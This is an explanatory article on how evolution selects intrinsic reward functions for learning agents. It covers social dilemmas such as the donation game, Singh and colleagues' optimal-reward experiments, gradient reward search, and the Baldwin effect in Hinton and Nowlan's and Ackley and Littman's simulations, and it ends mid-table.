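# How evolution selects intrinsic rewards in populations of learning agents facing social dilemmas

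## What is evolved and what is learned?

In experiments on the evolution of intrinsic rewards, agents are programs that choose actions in a simulated environment. Each agent inherits a reward function, which defines what counts as a good outcome, and uses it to learn how to behave by trial and error during its lifetime. A process modelled on natural selection changes the reward functions from one generation to the next. Researchers use these populations to find out when selection produces agents that cooperate and when it produces agents that exploit the cooperation of others.

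The interesting cases are social dilemmas, situations in which each individual does better by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if everyone does. The donation game is about the smallest example. A cooperator pays a cost c so that its partner gains a benefit b, where b > c > 0. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, describes the game as a simplified prisoner's dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are these:

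| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Player defects | b = 3 | 0 |

Defection brings 3 instead of 2 against a cooperating partner, and 0 instead of −1 against a defecting one. Either way, defecting earns c more, yet two cooperators get 2 each while two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator is free-riding, because it takes the benefit without contributing. The same problem arises in larger groups, as in a public goods game, where players contribute to a common pool, the pool grows by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share. If five players share a pool that triples, each unit returns only 0.6 to its contributor, but if all five contributed one unit, each would gain 2.

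### Learning within a lifetime

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving behaviour using a numerical signal. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, where a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

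Suppose such a learner plays the donation game once with each partner it meets, with its own payoff as its reward, and partners cooperate with probability p. Cooperation then brings 3p − 1 on average and defection brings 3p. Once the learner has tried both actions often enough to find that defection brings 1 more, it defects, even if it does not know p or the rules.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. In the one-shot donation game, a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other gains b, and mutual defection is the only outcome in which each player's action is the best reply to the other's. Q-learning agents can still settle into cooperating more often than they defect if their initial estimates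 are optimistic enough and they try random actions less than a fraction 1 − √(c/b) of the time, which is about 42% with b = 3 and c = 1. Defection would still give them a higher payoff, and Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates.

Repetition has a larger effect. When the same two players meet repeatedly and remember the previous round, a player who defects now can lose its partner's cooperation later. Geng and colleagues show that one cooperative strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, becomes stable among Q-learners once γ exceeds c/(b − c), which here is one half. This strategy cooperates after rounds in which both players did the same thing and defects after the others. These learners have no concern for their partners, so cooperation in a population of learners is not, on its own, evidence that anything unselfish has evolved.

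### Selection across lifetimes

Evolution requires variation that offspring inherit, and some variants must leave more copies than others. Fitness determines how many copies of an inherited trait enter the next generation. Mutation creates new variants through small or large random changes during copying.

In Nowak's model, the inherited trait is the behaviour itself. Each individual carries a fixed strategy for the repeated game and collects payoffs from a few interactions. Then, with a small probability, it switches to a random strategy (mutation). Otherwise, it picks another individual at random and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other's payoff exceeds its own. In populations of a thousand with fairly frequent mutation, this process led to full cooperation in the repeated donation game. Individuals in this model do not learn, whereas the agents of Geng and colleagues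 learn all their behaviour without inheriting any traits.

A two-timescale scheme lies in between. Agents inherit a reward function and learn a policy from it, in a loop:

1. Each new agent inherits a reward function from a parent. In the first generation, the reward functions are random or the experimenter picks them.
2. The agent acts, its reward function turns what happens into rewards, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the return. The reward function itself stays fixed throughout the agent's life.
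3. At the end, or at regular intervals, a fitness score sums up how well the agent did.
4. Reward functions of high-scoring agents enter the next generation in more copies than those of low-scoring agents, with random mutations, and the loop returns to step 1.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes the arrangement as two nested searches. The inner search looks for a good policy in an agent's particular environment. The outer search looks for a reward function that serves agents well across many environments. Some versions don't explicitly score reward functions. In the model of *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents give birth and die depending on their age and energy, and reward functions that lead to more surviving offspring become more common.

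### One generation by hand

Take ten agents whose reward functions differ in a single inherited number, w:

reward = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

Five agents have a selfish reward (w = 0). The other five have w = 1, so they value a point for their partner as much as a point for themselves. This is an other-regarding preference, a reward that depends on what others receive.

After step 1, the agents learn. With b = 3 and c = 1, switching from defection to cooperation changes an agent's own payoff by −1 and its partner's by +3, so it changes the agent's reward by 3w − 1. This change is −1 for agents with w = 0, which learn to defect, and +2 for agents with w = 1, which learn to cooperate whatever their partners do. The learned behavior changes from defection to cooperation at w = c/b, or one third.

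For the scoring, let every agent play each of the other nine once after it has learned, and let fitness be the sum of its own payoffs. An agent with w = 1 meets four cooperators and five defectors, and gets 4 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 3. An agent with w = 0 meets five cooperators and four defectors, and gets 5 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 15. If the number of copies is proportional to fitness and the population stays at ten, the result is as follows:

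| Inherited reward | Learned policy | Reward collected | Fitness | Expected copies per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | defect | 15 | 15 | 1.67 |
| w = 1 | cooperate | 26 | 3 | 0.33 |

Agents learn from reward, and the other-regarding agents collect more of it than the selfish ones, 26 against 15. But they leave a fifth as many copies, because reward is not part of the fitness score.

The expected number of agents with w = 1 falls from five to between one and two. If we round this to two, the average payoff per game drops from 1 to 0.4 in the next generation, and the selfish agents are still ahead. Their lead does not depend on starting with equal numbers. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that in a population of N where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a cooperator earns c + b/(N − 1) less per game than a defector,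 at any mix. For the ten agents that is 1 + 3/9, or 1.33, which matches the table (12 points over nine games). The second term arises because an agent never plays itself, so a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator has.

Mutation does little to help. Suppose it moves w up or down by 0.1. A child of a selfish agent may then have w = 0.1, but it still learns to defect and gets the same fitness as its parent. It takes four upward steps to cross one third, and until then selection can't favor a higher w because the increase doesn't affect fitness. A mutant that does cross learns to cooperate and gets lower fitness than the defectors.

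### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Extrinsic reward is the payoff that the environment gives an agent, here its own points from the donation game. Intrinsic reward is an inherited signal that the agent computes internally and learns from in addition to that payoff, or instead of it. In the example, it is w times the partner's payoff. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) also add the two rewards, but they compute the intrinsic part with a reward network, a small neural network whose weights evolve. Its inputs are the recent or expected rewards of all the players. They assume that every agent knows the others' rewards perfectly, and acknowledge that agents in real systems typically don't.

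Researchers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals, including the pleasure of food, arise inside its body, so a reward's origin cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic. They propose a continuum from rewards for things that contribute directly to reproductive success, such as eating, to rewards for things that contribute only indirectly, such as play. For social dilemmas, the simpler division by payoff is usually good enough.

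Fitness is different from both kinds of reward, and it can differ from the return even when there is no intrinsic reward. Wang and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 in episodes of 1,000 steps. In the return from the first step, a point earned at the last step has a weight of less than one ten-thousandth. But that point counts in full towards fitness, which is a moving average of the total undiscounted extrinsic reward per episode.

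The fourth quantity is the designer's goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate an agent's goals from its designer's and treat choosing the rewards that best serve the designer as an optimisation problem. Evolution is one way to approach that problem, but it selects for whatever fitness score the designer specified. Suppose the designer of the ten agents wanted the highest total payoff. Ten cooperators would have earned 2 each per game, but the copying rule used individual payoff and moved the population towards 0. Animals have no designer, so this quantity doesn't apply to them.

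### What happens to learned behaviour

In the hand-run example, only w passed from parent to child, so each new agent had to learn from scratch whether to cooperate. This is Darwinian inheritance, in which the policy's learned weights disappear with the agent. Singh and colleagues used this method, giving every new agent small random value estimates. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the offspring also receives a copy of the learned weights, so it begins with its parent's skills. The name comes from Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on traits they acquired during life.

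Researchers working with large neural networks have mostly had a practical reason to prefer Lamarckian inheritance, since learning from scratch in every generation takes a lot of computation. The usual method is population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, copies and mutates the settings of the more successful ones, and usually copies their weights too. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to tune hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that learning itself does not adjust, such as the size of each update. In one version, an agent that ranks in the bottom fifth of the population replaces its weights and settings with those of a random agent from the top fifth. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training. Agents can copy at different times, so there are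 no separate generations. Performance was worse when Jaderberg and colleagues switched off either the copying of weights or the copying and mutation of settings.

An evolved reward fits easily into this scheme, since the algorithm can treat the parameters of a reward function as additional settings. Wang and colleagues did this, and copied the policy weights too. But copying the weights, a Lamarckian shortcut, makes the results harder to interpret. If a mutation moves w from 0.3 to 0.4, the new agent starts with the policy of a defector, and for a while its score reflects what its parent learned under a different reward. Wang and colleagues made evolution wait four million agent steps before acting on an agent, so that the fitness estimates would be more accurate. Short comparisons are also risky because, as *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes, the method greedily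 picks whatever is ahead at the moment of comparison, which can lead to low performance later in training.

### Three choices that decide the outcome

Selfish rewards won in the hand-run generation mainly because of three features of the example's set-up, all of which Wang and colleagues varied.

Which rewards evolve depends partly on who meets whom. The ten agents met everyone equally often. If they had met only their own kind, the other-regarding agents would have earned 2 per game and the selfish ones 0, so selection would have favored the other-regarding agents instead. Biologists measure this sorting by relatedness, and partial sorting can be enough to reverse the direction of selection.

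The result also depends on whose success counts as fitness. If encounters stay mixed but each agent is credited with the payoffs of both players in its games, an agent with w = 1 now scores 26 and a selfish one scores 10. The agents behave exactly as before.

The remaining choice is whether agents carry their own reward functions or share one. If both players in a game learn from the same reward function, both cooperate or both defect, so an agent with a selfish reward never exploits one with an unselfish reward. In the main design of Wang and colleagues, five players with separate policies shared a single reward network during each episode. This restored cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest, two simulated foraging games where individually evolved rewards had achieved little under random matching. However, the shared networks evolved according to the group's total score, while the individual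 networks had evolved according to individual scores, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from sharing.

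## Why would selection favour a reward that differs from fitness?

The simplest reward for an agent is its own fitness, received as it accrues. If fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime, each meal gives one point and everything else gives none. Animals seem to find other things rewarding too. Singh and colleagues recall findings that hungry rats would sometimes rather explore unfamiliar spaces than eat, and that monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Evolution seems to have built in these rewards, since the animals had not learned to associate them with food. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is useful.

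In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed a general account of how selection could favour a reward that differs from fitness. Their account concerns a single learner with no rivals or partners, so it does not address cooperation.

### The optimal reward function

Let R be the set of reward functions an agent could inherit, and P the distribution of environments it could be born into. The optimal reward function is then

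r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where h is the life of agent A(r) in an environment drawn from P.

Here A(r) is the agent that learns from reward r, h is the record of what it observes and does from birth to death, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The expectation E averages over environments and over chance events within a life. The reward affects fitness only through the behaviour the agent learns from it, so the same reward can be good for one kind of learner and bad for another.

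The set of candidate rewards, R, always includes a fitness-based reward, one whose total over a lifetime equals fitness. By definition, then, the best reward in R does at least as well as the fitness-based one. We need experiments to find out whether some other reward does better, and by how much.

Singh and colleagues scored a candidate reward by running many newborn agents through whole lives, each in a randomly drawn environment, and averaging their fitness. In their first two experiments, they scored every candidate on a grid this way. Nothing reproduced or mutated, so the results show which rewards selection would favour if the search were thorough, but not whether evolution would find them.

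### Water, boxes and worms

The 2009 paper begins with an agent that lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners differ from life to life. Each meal adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

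Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents are hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate less because they spent more time drinking.

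The small negative rewards for hunger also encourage exploration. The agents used Q-learning and started with value estimates close to zero. If each hungry step gives a slightly negative reward, any action an agent has tried soon looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so it keeps exploring. A reward of exactly zero for hunger does not have this effect, and rewards of that kind did very poorly. For a fair comparison, Singh and colleagues therefore also let fitness-based rewards take two values, one for meals and one for everything else.

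In the next experiment the grid contains two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat, and then the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In one condition agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The search covered 54,000 reward functions, and Singh and colleagues give the best ones in full:

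| State | Best reward, food throughout | Fitness-based, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half | Fitness-based, food in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
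| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was available throughout life, opening a box was rewarding even if the agent failed to eat. In the longer life with no food in the first half, opening a box was merely penalised less than the alternatives (−0.01 against −0.05). That difference was enough to make agents practise opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps. When food arrived, they collected it at a nearly constant rate from the start, while agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn to open boxes for food. The grid of candidate reward values was coarse and hand-chosen, so the ranking of the states is more informative than the exact figures.

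Agents with the best reward also ended up running back and forth between the boxes and eating from both, whereas agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running was better because, on average, the trip took fewer than ten steps and a box took ten to close. Singh and colleagues had chosen the closing probability to make the trip shorter than the wait.

These two experiments report fitness as curves. The third, from the 2010 paper, reports totals, and the gap is very large. A bird lives for 10,000 steps in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird notices a worm only when standing on it. It learns a model of its world by counting what followed each action, then plans with that model as though its current observation contained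 all the relevant information.

The candidate rewards had two parts. One was a bonus for eating. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so it rewards doing things the bird has not done lately. A search over the two weights gave this result:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not-recent actions | Worms eaten per life |
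|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-based bird ate about one worm and then got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had found food before. A bird acting at random did over fifty times better. Under the best reward, an action the bird has not taken for ten steps earns a reward of 0.89, about six times the bonus for a worm. The bird's model is just as wrong as before, but the bird keeps checking all three corridors. The best reward still gives eating a positive weight, because otherwise the bird would eat a worm only when it happened to try that action.

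### Limits on the agent

In each of these worlds, the fitness-based reward correctly matches what selection favours, but the agent cannot use it well. The box agents die before they learn the best policy, and the bird cannot see or remember enough to plan. Rewarding the box agents for opening boxes, and the bird for revisiting neglected corridors, compensates for these limitations.

For the same reason, a temporary bonus would not be enough. The bird needs to explore for as long as it lives. Engineers often add shaping rewards, which are designed to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy, and whose influence fades as learning proceeds. In the worm world, the policy that looks optimal under the fitness-based reward is the one that gets stuck, so a reward that leaves it unchanged doesn't help.

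If an agent's limits cause the difference between the best reward and fitness, removing those limits should remove the difference. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer's objective, worms eaten, takes the place of fitness. They searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so its reward makes no difference. At depth 8 it can find a route to the worm from anywhere, and the plain reward for eating already produces optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the plain reward gives a bird too far from the worm no basis for choosing between its options, and the added reward for actions it has not taken recently makes it search systematically. Sometimes this helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

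They then varied the kind of limit. In one world the worm was hidden, as before. Another had a dark room of two squares that the agent could not tell apart. A third had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm, while the agent's model assumed that its movements did not depend on where the worm was. For the last two, the candidate rewards could include a penalty for places where the agent's predictions had been poor. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps, averaged over long runs:

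| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Rewarded for eating only | 0.0086 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Reference agent without the limit, or the best detour | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward discouraged entering the room, so agents walked around it, nearly matching the best possible detour. In the hidden-worm world, the best reward recovered about two thirds of what an agent achieved by keeping track of the corridors it had already checked. Reward can therefore partly make up for an ability the agent lacks.

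Sorg and colleagues designed these worlds to expose particular weaknesses, so they also tried a standard problem, in which an agent swings a two-part arm to raise its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. Agents rewarded for the height of the tip did better than agents rewarded only for finishing quickly, at every resolution of their value estimates except the coarsest. Rewarding height often improved performance more than increasing the resolution did.

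Singh and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. This is nearly true by definition, since their unlimited agent is the best possible rule for turning past observations into actions, and no reward can improve on that. They cite a related argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that people who fully understood the causal structure of the world would do best by simply wanting as many descendants as possible. On their account, selection favours valuing food and sex because people lack this understanding. No real learner is close to the unlimited case. Even one that would eventually find the best policy collects less fitness while it is learning, and that period counts toward its total fitness.

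### Searching for rewards by evolution or by gradient

Testing every candidate is feasible when four or seven numbers define the reward, but it quickly becomes impossible for richer rewards. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead searched for rewards in the food-and-water world with genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. The inherited trait was a small program that calculated the reward, and the programs whose agents ate more across a range of environments were used to produce later generations.

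In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) evolved programs that serve as reward functions. When the programs could read only hunger and thirst, as the original rewards did, evolution found a reward that beat the best of the 3,240, since it was not confined to their grid. Adding the agent's two coordinates made the space of programs much larger. Progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but then overtook the two-input version and ended with a slightly better reward. Adding two or four irrelevant inputs, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4, slowed evolution only a little. Niekum and colleagues suggest that the approach is most useful when environments vary, when they change over time, or when lives are short, which fits the account based on limits.

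Evolution uses only one number from each life, its fitness. A gradient method also calculates how a small change in the reward would have altered that number. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) recorded an agent's life, then used the chain rule to trace fitness back through every learning update to the reward values. They adjusted each value slightly in the direction that would have raised fitness and ran another life.

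In the food-and-water world, Dabney and Barto's search took just over 100 lives and a few minutes, whereas they estimated that exhaustive or genetic search would take hours. The reward their search found did almost as well as the one from exhaustive search, and slightly worse than a hand-made reward of 1.0 for a meal and −0.1 otherwise, which ignores thirst. Dabney and Barto used a different learning algorithm from Singh and colleagues, so a thirst penalty that helps one learner may help another less.

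This faster method needs a known, differentiable formula for fitness. A life with no fitness provides no gradient, so Dabney and Barto took a random step when that happened. Selection, by contrast, works with any score that ranks individuals, including the number of offspring.

In a simple navigation task, using the true long-run value of each state as its reward worked worse than using random negative rewards. The agent found a loop of states that repeatedly gave it reward, and stayed there without reaching the goal.

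Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a gradient method with formal convergence guarantees that uses the agent's experience to change its reward within its lifetime, unlike the two-timescale scheme. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, propose that brains might do something similar by selection. Patterns of neural activity that encode reward functions would copy themselves, vary and compete within one individual. They did not test this idea experimentally, and they acknowledge that the neural mechanisms are hypothetical.

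### When the environment contains other learners

All of this work assumes that P, the distribution of environments, stays the same whatever reward the agent has. For example, making a bird more curious doesn't change how worms behave. In a social dilemma, however, the other agents are part of the environment, and their behaviour depends on their own rewards and on what they learn about their partners.

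The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 is enough to show the difference. Suppose two agents stay together long enough for both to learn, and each simply learns the better reply to what the other currently does. Some partners are selfish (w = 0) and some are unselfish (w = 1), as before. A third kind, the matcher, gets its own payoff plus a bonus of 2 whenever both players do the same thing. A matcher learns to cooperate with a cooperator, since 2 + 2 is more than 3, and to defect against a defector. Once learning has settled, the agent's own payoff per round, which is its fitness, is as follows:

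| Agent's reward | Selfish partner | Unselfish partner | Matching partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (w = 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unselfish (w = 1) | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The selfish reward gives higher fitness against selfish and unselfish partners, and the unselfish reward gives higher fitness against matchers, so which of the two is better depends on the rewards of the rest of the population. With random pairing, the unselfish reward has the higher average fitness only if matchers make up more than a third of the partners, because relative to the selfish reward it gains 2 with each matcher and loses 1 with anyone else.

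Limits on learning still matter here, because a selfish agent that could foresee how a matcher would respond would also cooperate with it and earn 2. But selection now changes the agent's partners as well as the agent, so a reward that spreads can alter the conditions that made it successful. The best reward is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fitness-based one only while the partners stay the same.

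## How do inherited evaluation and lifetime learning affect each other's evolution?

The agents in Singh and colleagues' work inherited a reward but no behaviour. If agents also inherit a starting policy, selection can improve behaviour by favouring either rewards that teach the right behaviour or starting policies that already produce it. Learning then changes which starting policies are passed on, and a good starting policy reduces the need for a reward that teaches well.

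In 1896, James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan separately proposed that learning could influence genetic evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive and reproduce. If the environment is stable, genes that make the behaviour quicker to learn spread until later generations need little or no learning.

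### One right combination in a million

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the effect with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each individual has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million (2^20) wiring patterns improves its fitness. A separate gene controls each connection and comes in three versions, or alleles. A 1 puts the connection in, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? leaves a switch that the individual sets by learning. To learn, the individual sets all its switches at random on each trial and keeps the settings if the network is right.

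The population has 1,000 individuals. At the start, each gene is a ? with probability one half, and a 1 or a 0 with probability one quarter each. Every individual gets 1,000 learning trials, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

fitness = 1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of trials left when it finds the right network. An individual that succeeds on trial 10 has 990 trials left and a fitness of 19.8. Success on trial 900 gives a fitness of only 2.9. An individual that never succeeds gets 1, and one born with the right wiring gets 20. Offspring combine their parents' genes, including the ?s, but not the switch settings that the parents found.

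Without learning, one genome has a fitness of 20 and all the others have 1. A genome with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection has nothing to work with until the full combination turns up by chance. Learning changes this for genomes whose fixed genes are all correct. With k switches left, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^k, and the formula gives these averages:

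| Switches left to learn | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 19.7 |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | correct from birth | 20 |

Learning creates a slope around the isolated fitness peak. Genomes with even one wrong fixed gene still get a fitness of 1, but about three of the 1,000 individuals in the first generation have no wrong gene (0.75^20 × 1,000). They typically have about 13 switches to set by learning, so each has an 11% chance of success. Any that succeed have more offspring, and some of these have fewer switches to set. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, populations of learners found the right network after far fewer than 2^20 individuals, while populations without learning never found it.

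Learning also helps preserve the solution. When an individual with the right genome mates with one that has a different genome, their offspring usually lose the exact combination. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that a good genome leaves more than one good offspring on average with learning but fewer than one without it, so without learning it would die out even if evolution discovered it many times.

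The ? alleles did not disappear, because selection against them weakens as a learner has fewer of them. For a learner with ten ? alleles, replacing one with the correct allele raises average fitness by 48%, from 7.9 to 11.6. Replacing the last one raises it by 0.2%. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, note that some individuals were born with all 20 connections correct, but a learner with only a few ? alleles has almost the same fitness.

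In this model, the experimenters decide what counts as success. Hinton and Nowlan point out that an organism must evolve the ability to recognise success before learning can help it. They add that some traits genes now specify directly may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors learned to reach.

### Agents that inherit both goals and behaviour

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, made the ability to judge success part of what evolves. Their agents inherit two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what an agent observes into a single number, which stands for how good its situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. The action network chooses where to move. Its starting weights are inherited, but learning changes them. At each step:

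1. The agent evaluates its current situation.
2. It subtracts its evaluation at the previous step, and the difference is the reward for its last action.
3. Learning makes that action more likely in similar situations if the reward is positive, and less likely if it is negative.
4. The updated action network chooses the next move.

The evaluation network is therefore an early example of a reward network, and all of the reward is intrinsic. An agent learns from eating only if eating changes its evaluation. If the network gives a positive weight to the nearness of plants, which are food, a step towards a plant raises the evaluation and the agent learns to approach plants. With a negative weight, the same learning rule teaches the agent to avoid plants, and it may starve.

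The agents live on a grid with plants, walls, carnivores and trees where they can hide. Moving uses energy, and an agent dies if it runs out of energy or if carnivores damage it enough. An agent with enough energy reproduces, either by copying its genes with mutations or by combining them with those of a nearby agent. Selection happens only through births and deaths, without an explicit fitness score. Inheritance is Darwinian, so offspring don't inherit what their parents learned.

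Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that only evolved or only learned. They also tested agents with fixed random networks and agents that moved at random. Mitchell and Forrest report that the populations that did both took longest to go extinct, closely followed by those that only learned, while those that only evolved died out much sooner.

The original publication gives few of the settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the world on a 100 × 100 grid and ran 4,000 populations in each condition. They stopped each run when the last agent died, or after 2,000 steps:

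| Condition | Average survival of the population (steps) | Still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither, fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Neither, random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The first two conditions rank in the same order as in the original. Adding learning to an evolving population gained 239 steps, while adding evolution to a learning population gained 61. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because mutations did more harm than selection could undo in so short a time. With a limit of 2,000 steps, the experiment mostly measures how populations cope early on, before selection has had much time to improve either network.

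Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. These populations survived for 1,277 steps with evolution and learning and 1,149 with learning only. So changing the form of the policy and the evaluation extended survival more than adding evolution to the neural learners did. This fits the earlier finding that a reward's value depends on the agent that learns from it.

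### What happens to the evaluation once the behaviour is innate

Ackley and Littman let one successful population run for more than three million steps, far beyond the original time limit, to see how the two networks evolved. They looked at which genes stayed the same across the population. A gene that matters for survival varies little because carriers of harmful mutations leave fewer offspring, while mutations accumulate in genes that don't matter.

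Mitchell and Forrest report that early in Ackley and Littman's simulation, the genes that made the evaluation network rate nearby food as good varied little, while those for the action network's starting weights varied more. Agents had to learn to approach food, which required the right evaluation. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a Baldwin effect, in which agents had come to approach food from birth and no longer needed the evaluation to teach them.

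They called a related effect shielding. A well-adapted starting policy protects a poor evaluation from selection, because selection acts on evaluation genes only through the behaviour that agents learn from them. Suppose an agent lives for 1,000 steps and gains one unit of energy for every step on which it approaches food. If it takes 200 steps to learn this from a good evaluation and never learns it from a bad one, it gains 800 units with the good evaluation and none with the bad one. If it approaches food from birth and keeps doing so, it gains 1,000 units with either evaluation, so the difference between them no longer affects fitness.

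A bad evaluation can still do harm, however, because it penalises the innate behaviour, which the agent may then unlearn. If unlearning takes 900 steps, the agent loses 100 units, so selection on the evaluation is weaker but still present. The evaluation is completely shielded from selection only if learning can barely change the innate behaviour. The kind of update that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe could have this effect. When firing leads to a negative reward, the weights of an output unit that fires with probability 0.99 change one-fortieth as much as those of a unit that fires with probability 0.6. Genes for a strong innate tendency would therefore also make the tendency hard to unlearn.

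This drift could mislead anyone who tries to infer from an evolved reward what selection has favoured. In a population that cooperates from birth, for instance, the rewards may have drifted so far that they would no longer teach a newcomer to cooperate. But there is little evidence for such drift. The analysis of genes comes from a single population, and Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's runs are too short to test for it, and the researchers leave both the Baldwin effect and shielding to future work.

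### When learning speeds up genetic change and when it slows it down

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the Baldwin effect is important only if evolution would have trouble finding a solution without learning. If small genetic changes already improve fitness steadily, learning adds little. Their fitness landscape, which has a single peak, is an extreme case, but *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) cites work by Giles Mayley that found the effect in a standard family of artificial landscapes with many peaks and valleys.

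Even in the original example, whether learning speeds up evolution depends on the starting population. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) recounts an objection that Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari raised in 2015. When correct and incorrect alleles each started at a frequency of one half, evolution took as many generations on average to find the solution with learning as without it. Two years later, Fontanari and Santos showed that learning did make evolution significantly faster under Hinton and Nowlan's own conditions, in which half the alleles start as ?s.

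The amount of learning also matters. Suppose we change the number of trials in Hinton and Nowlan's model and measure n as a share of the new total. Consider again a genome with ten switches left and the fitness advantage of fixing one of them correctly:

| Learning trials per life | Fitness advantage of fixing one of ten switches |
|---|---|
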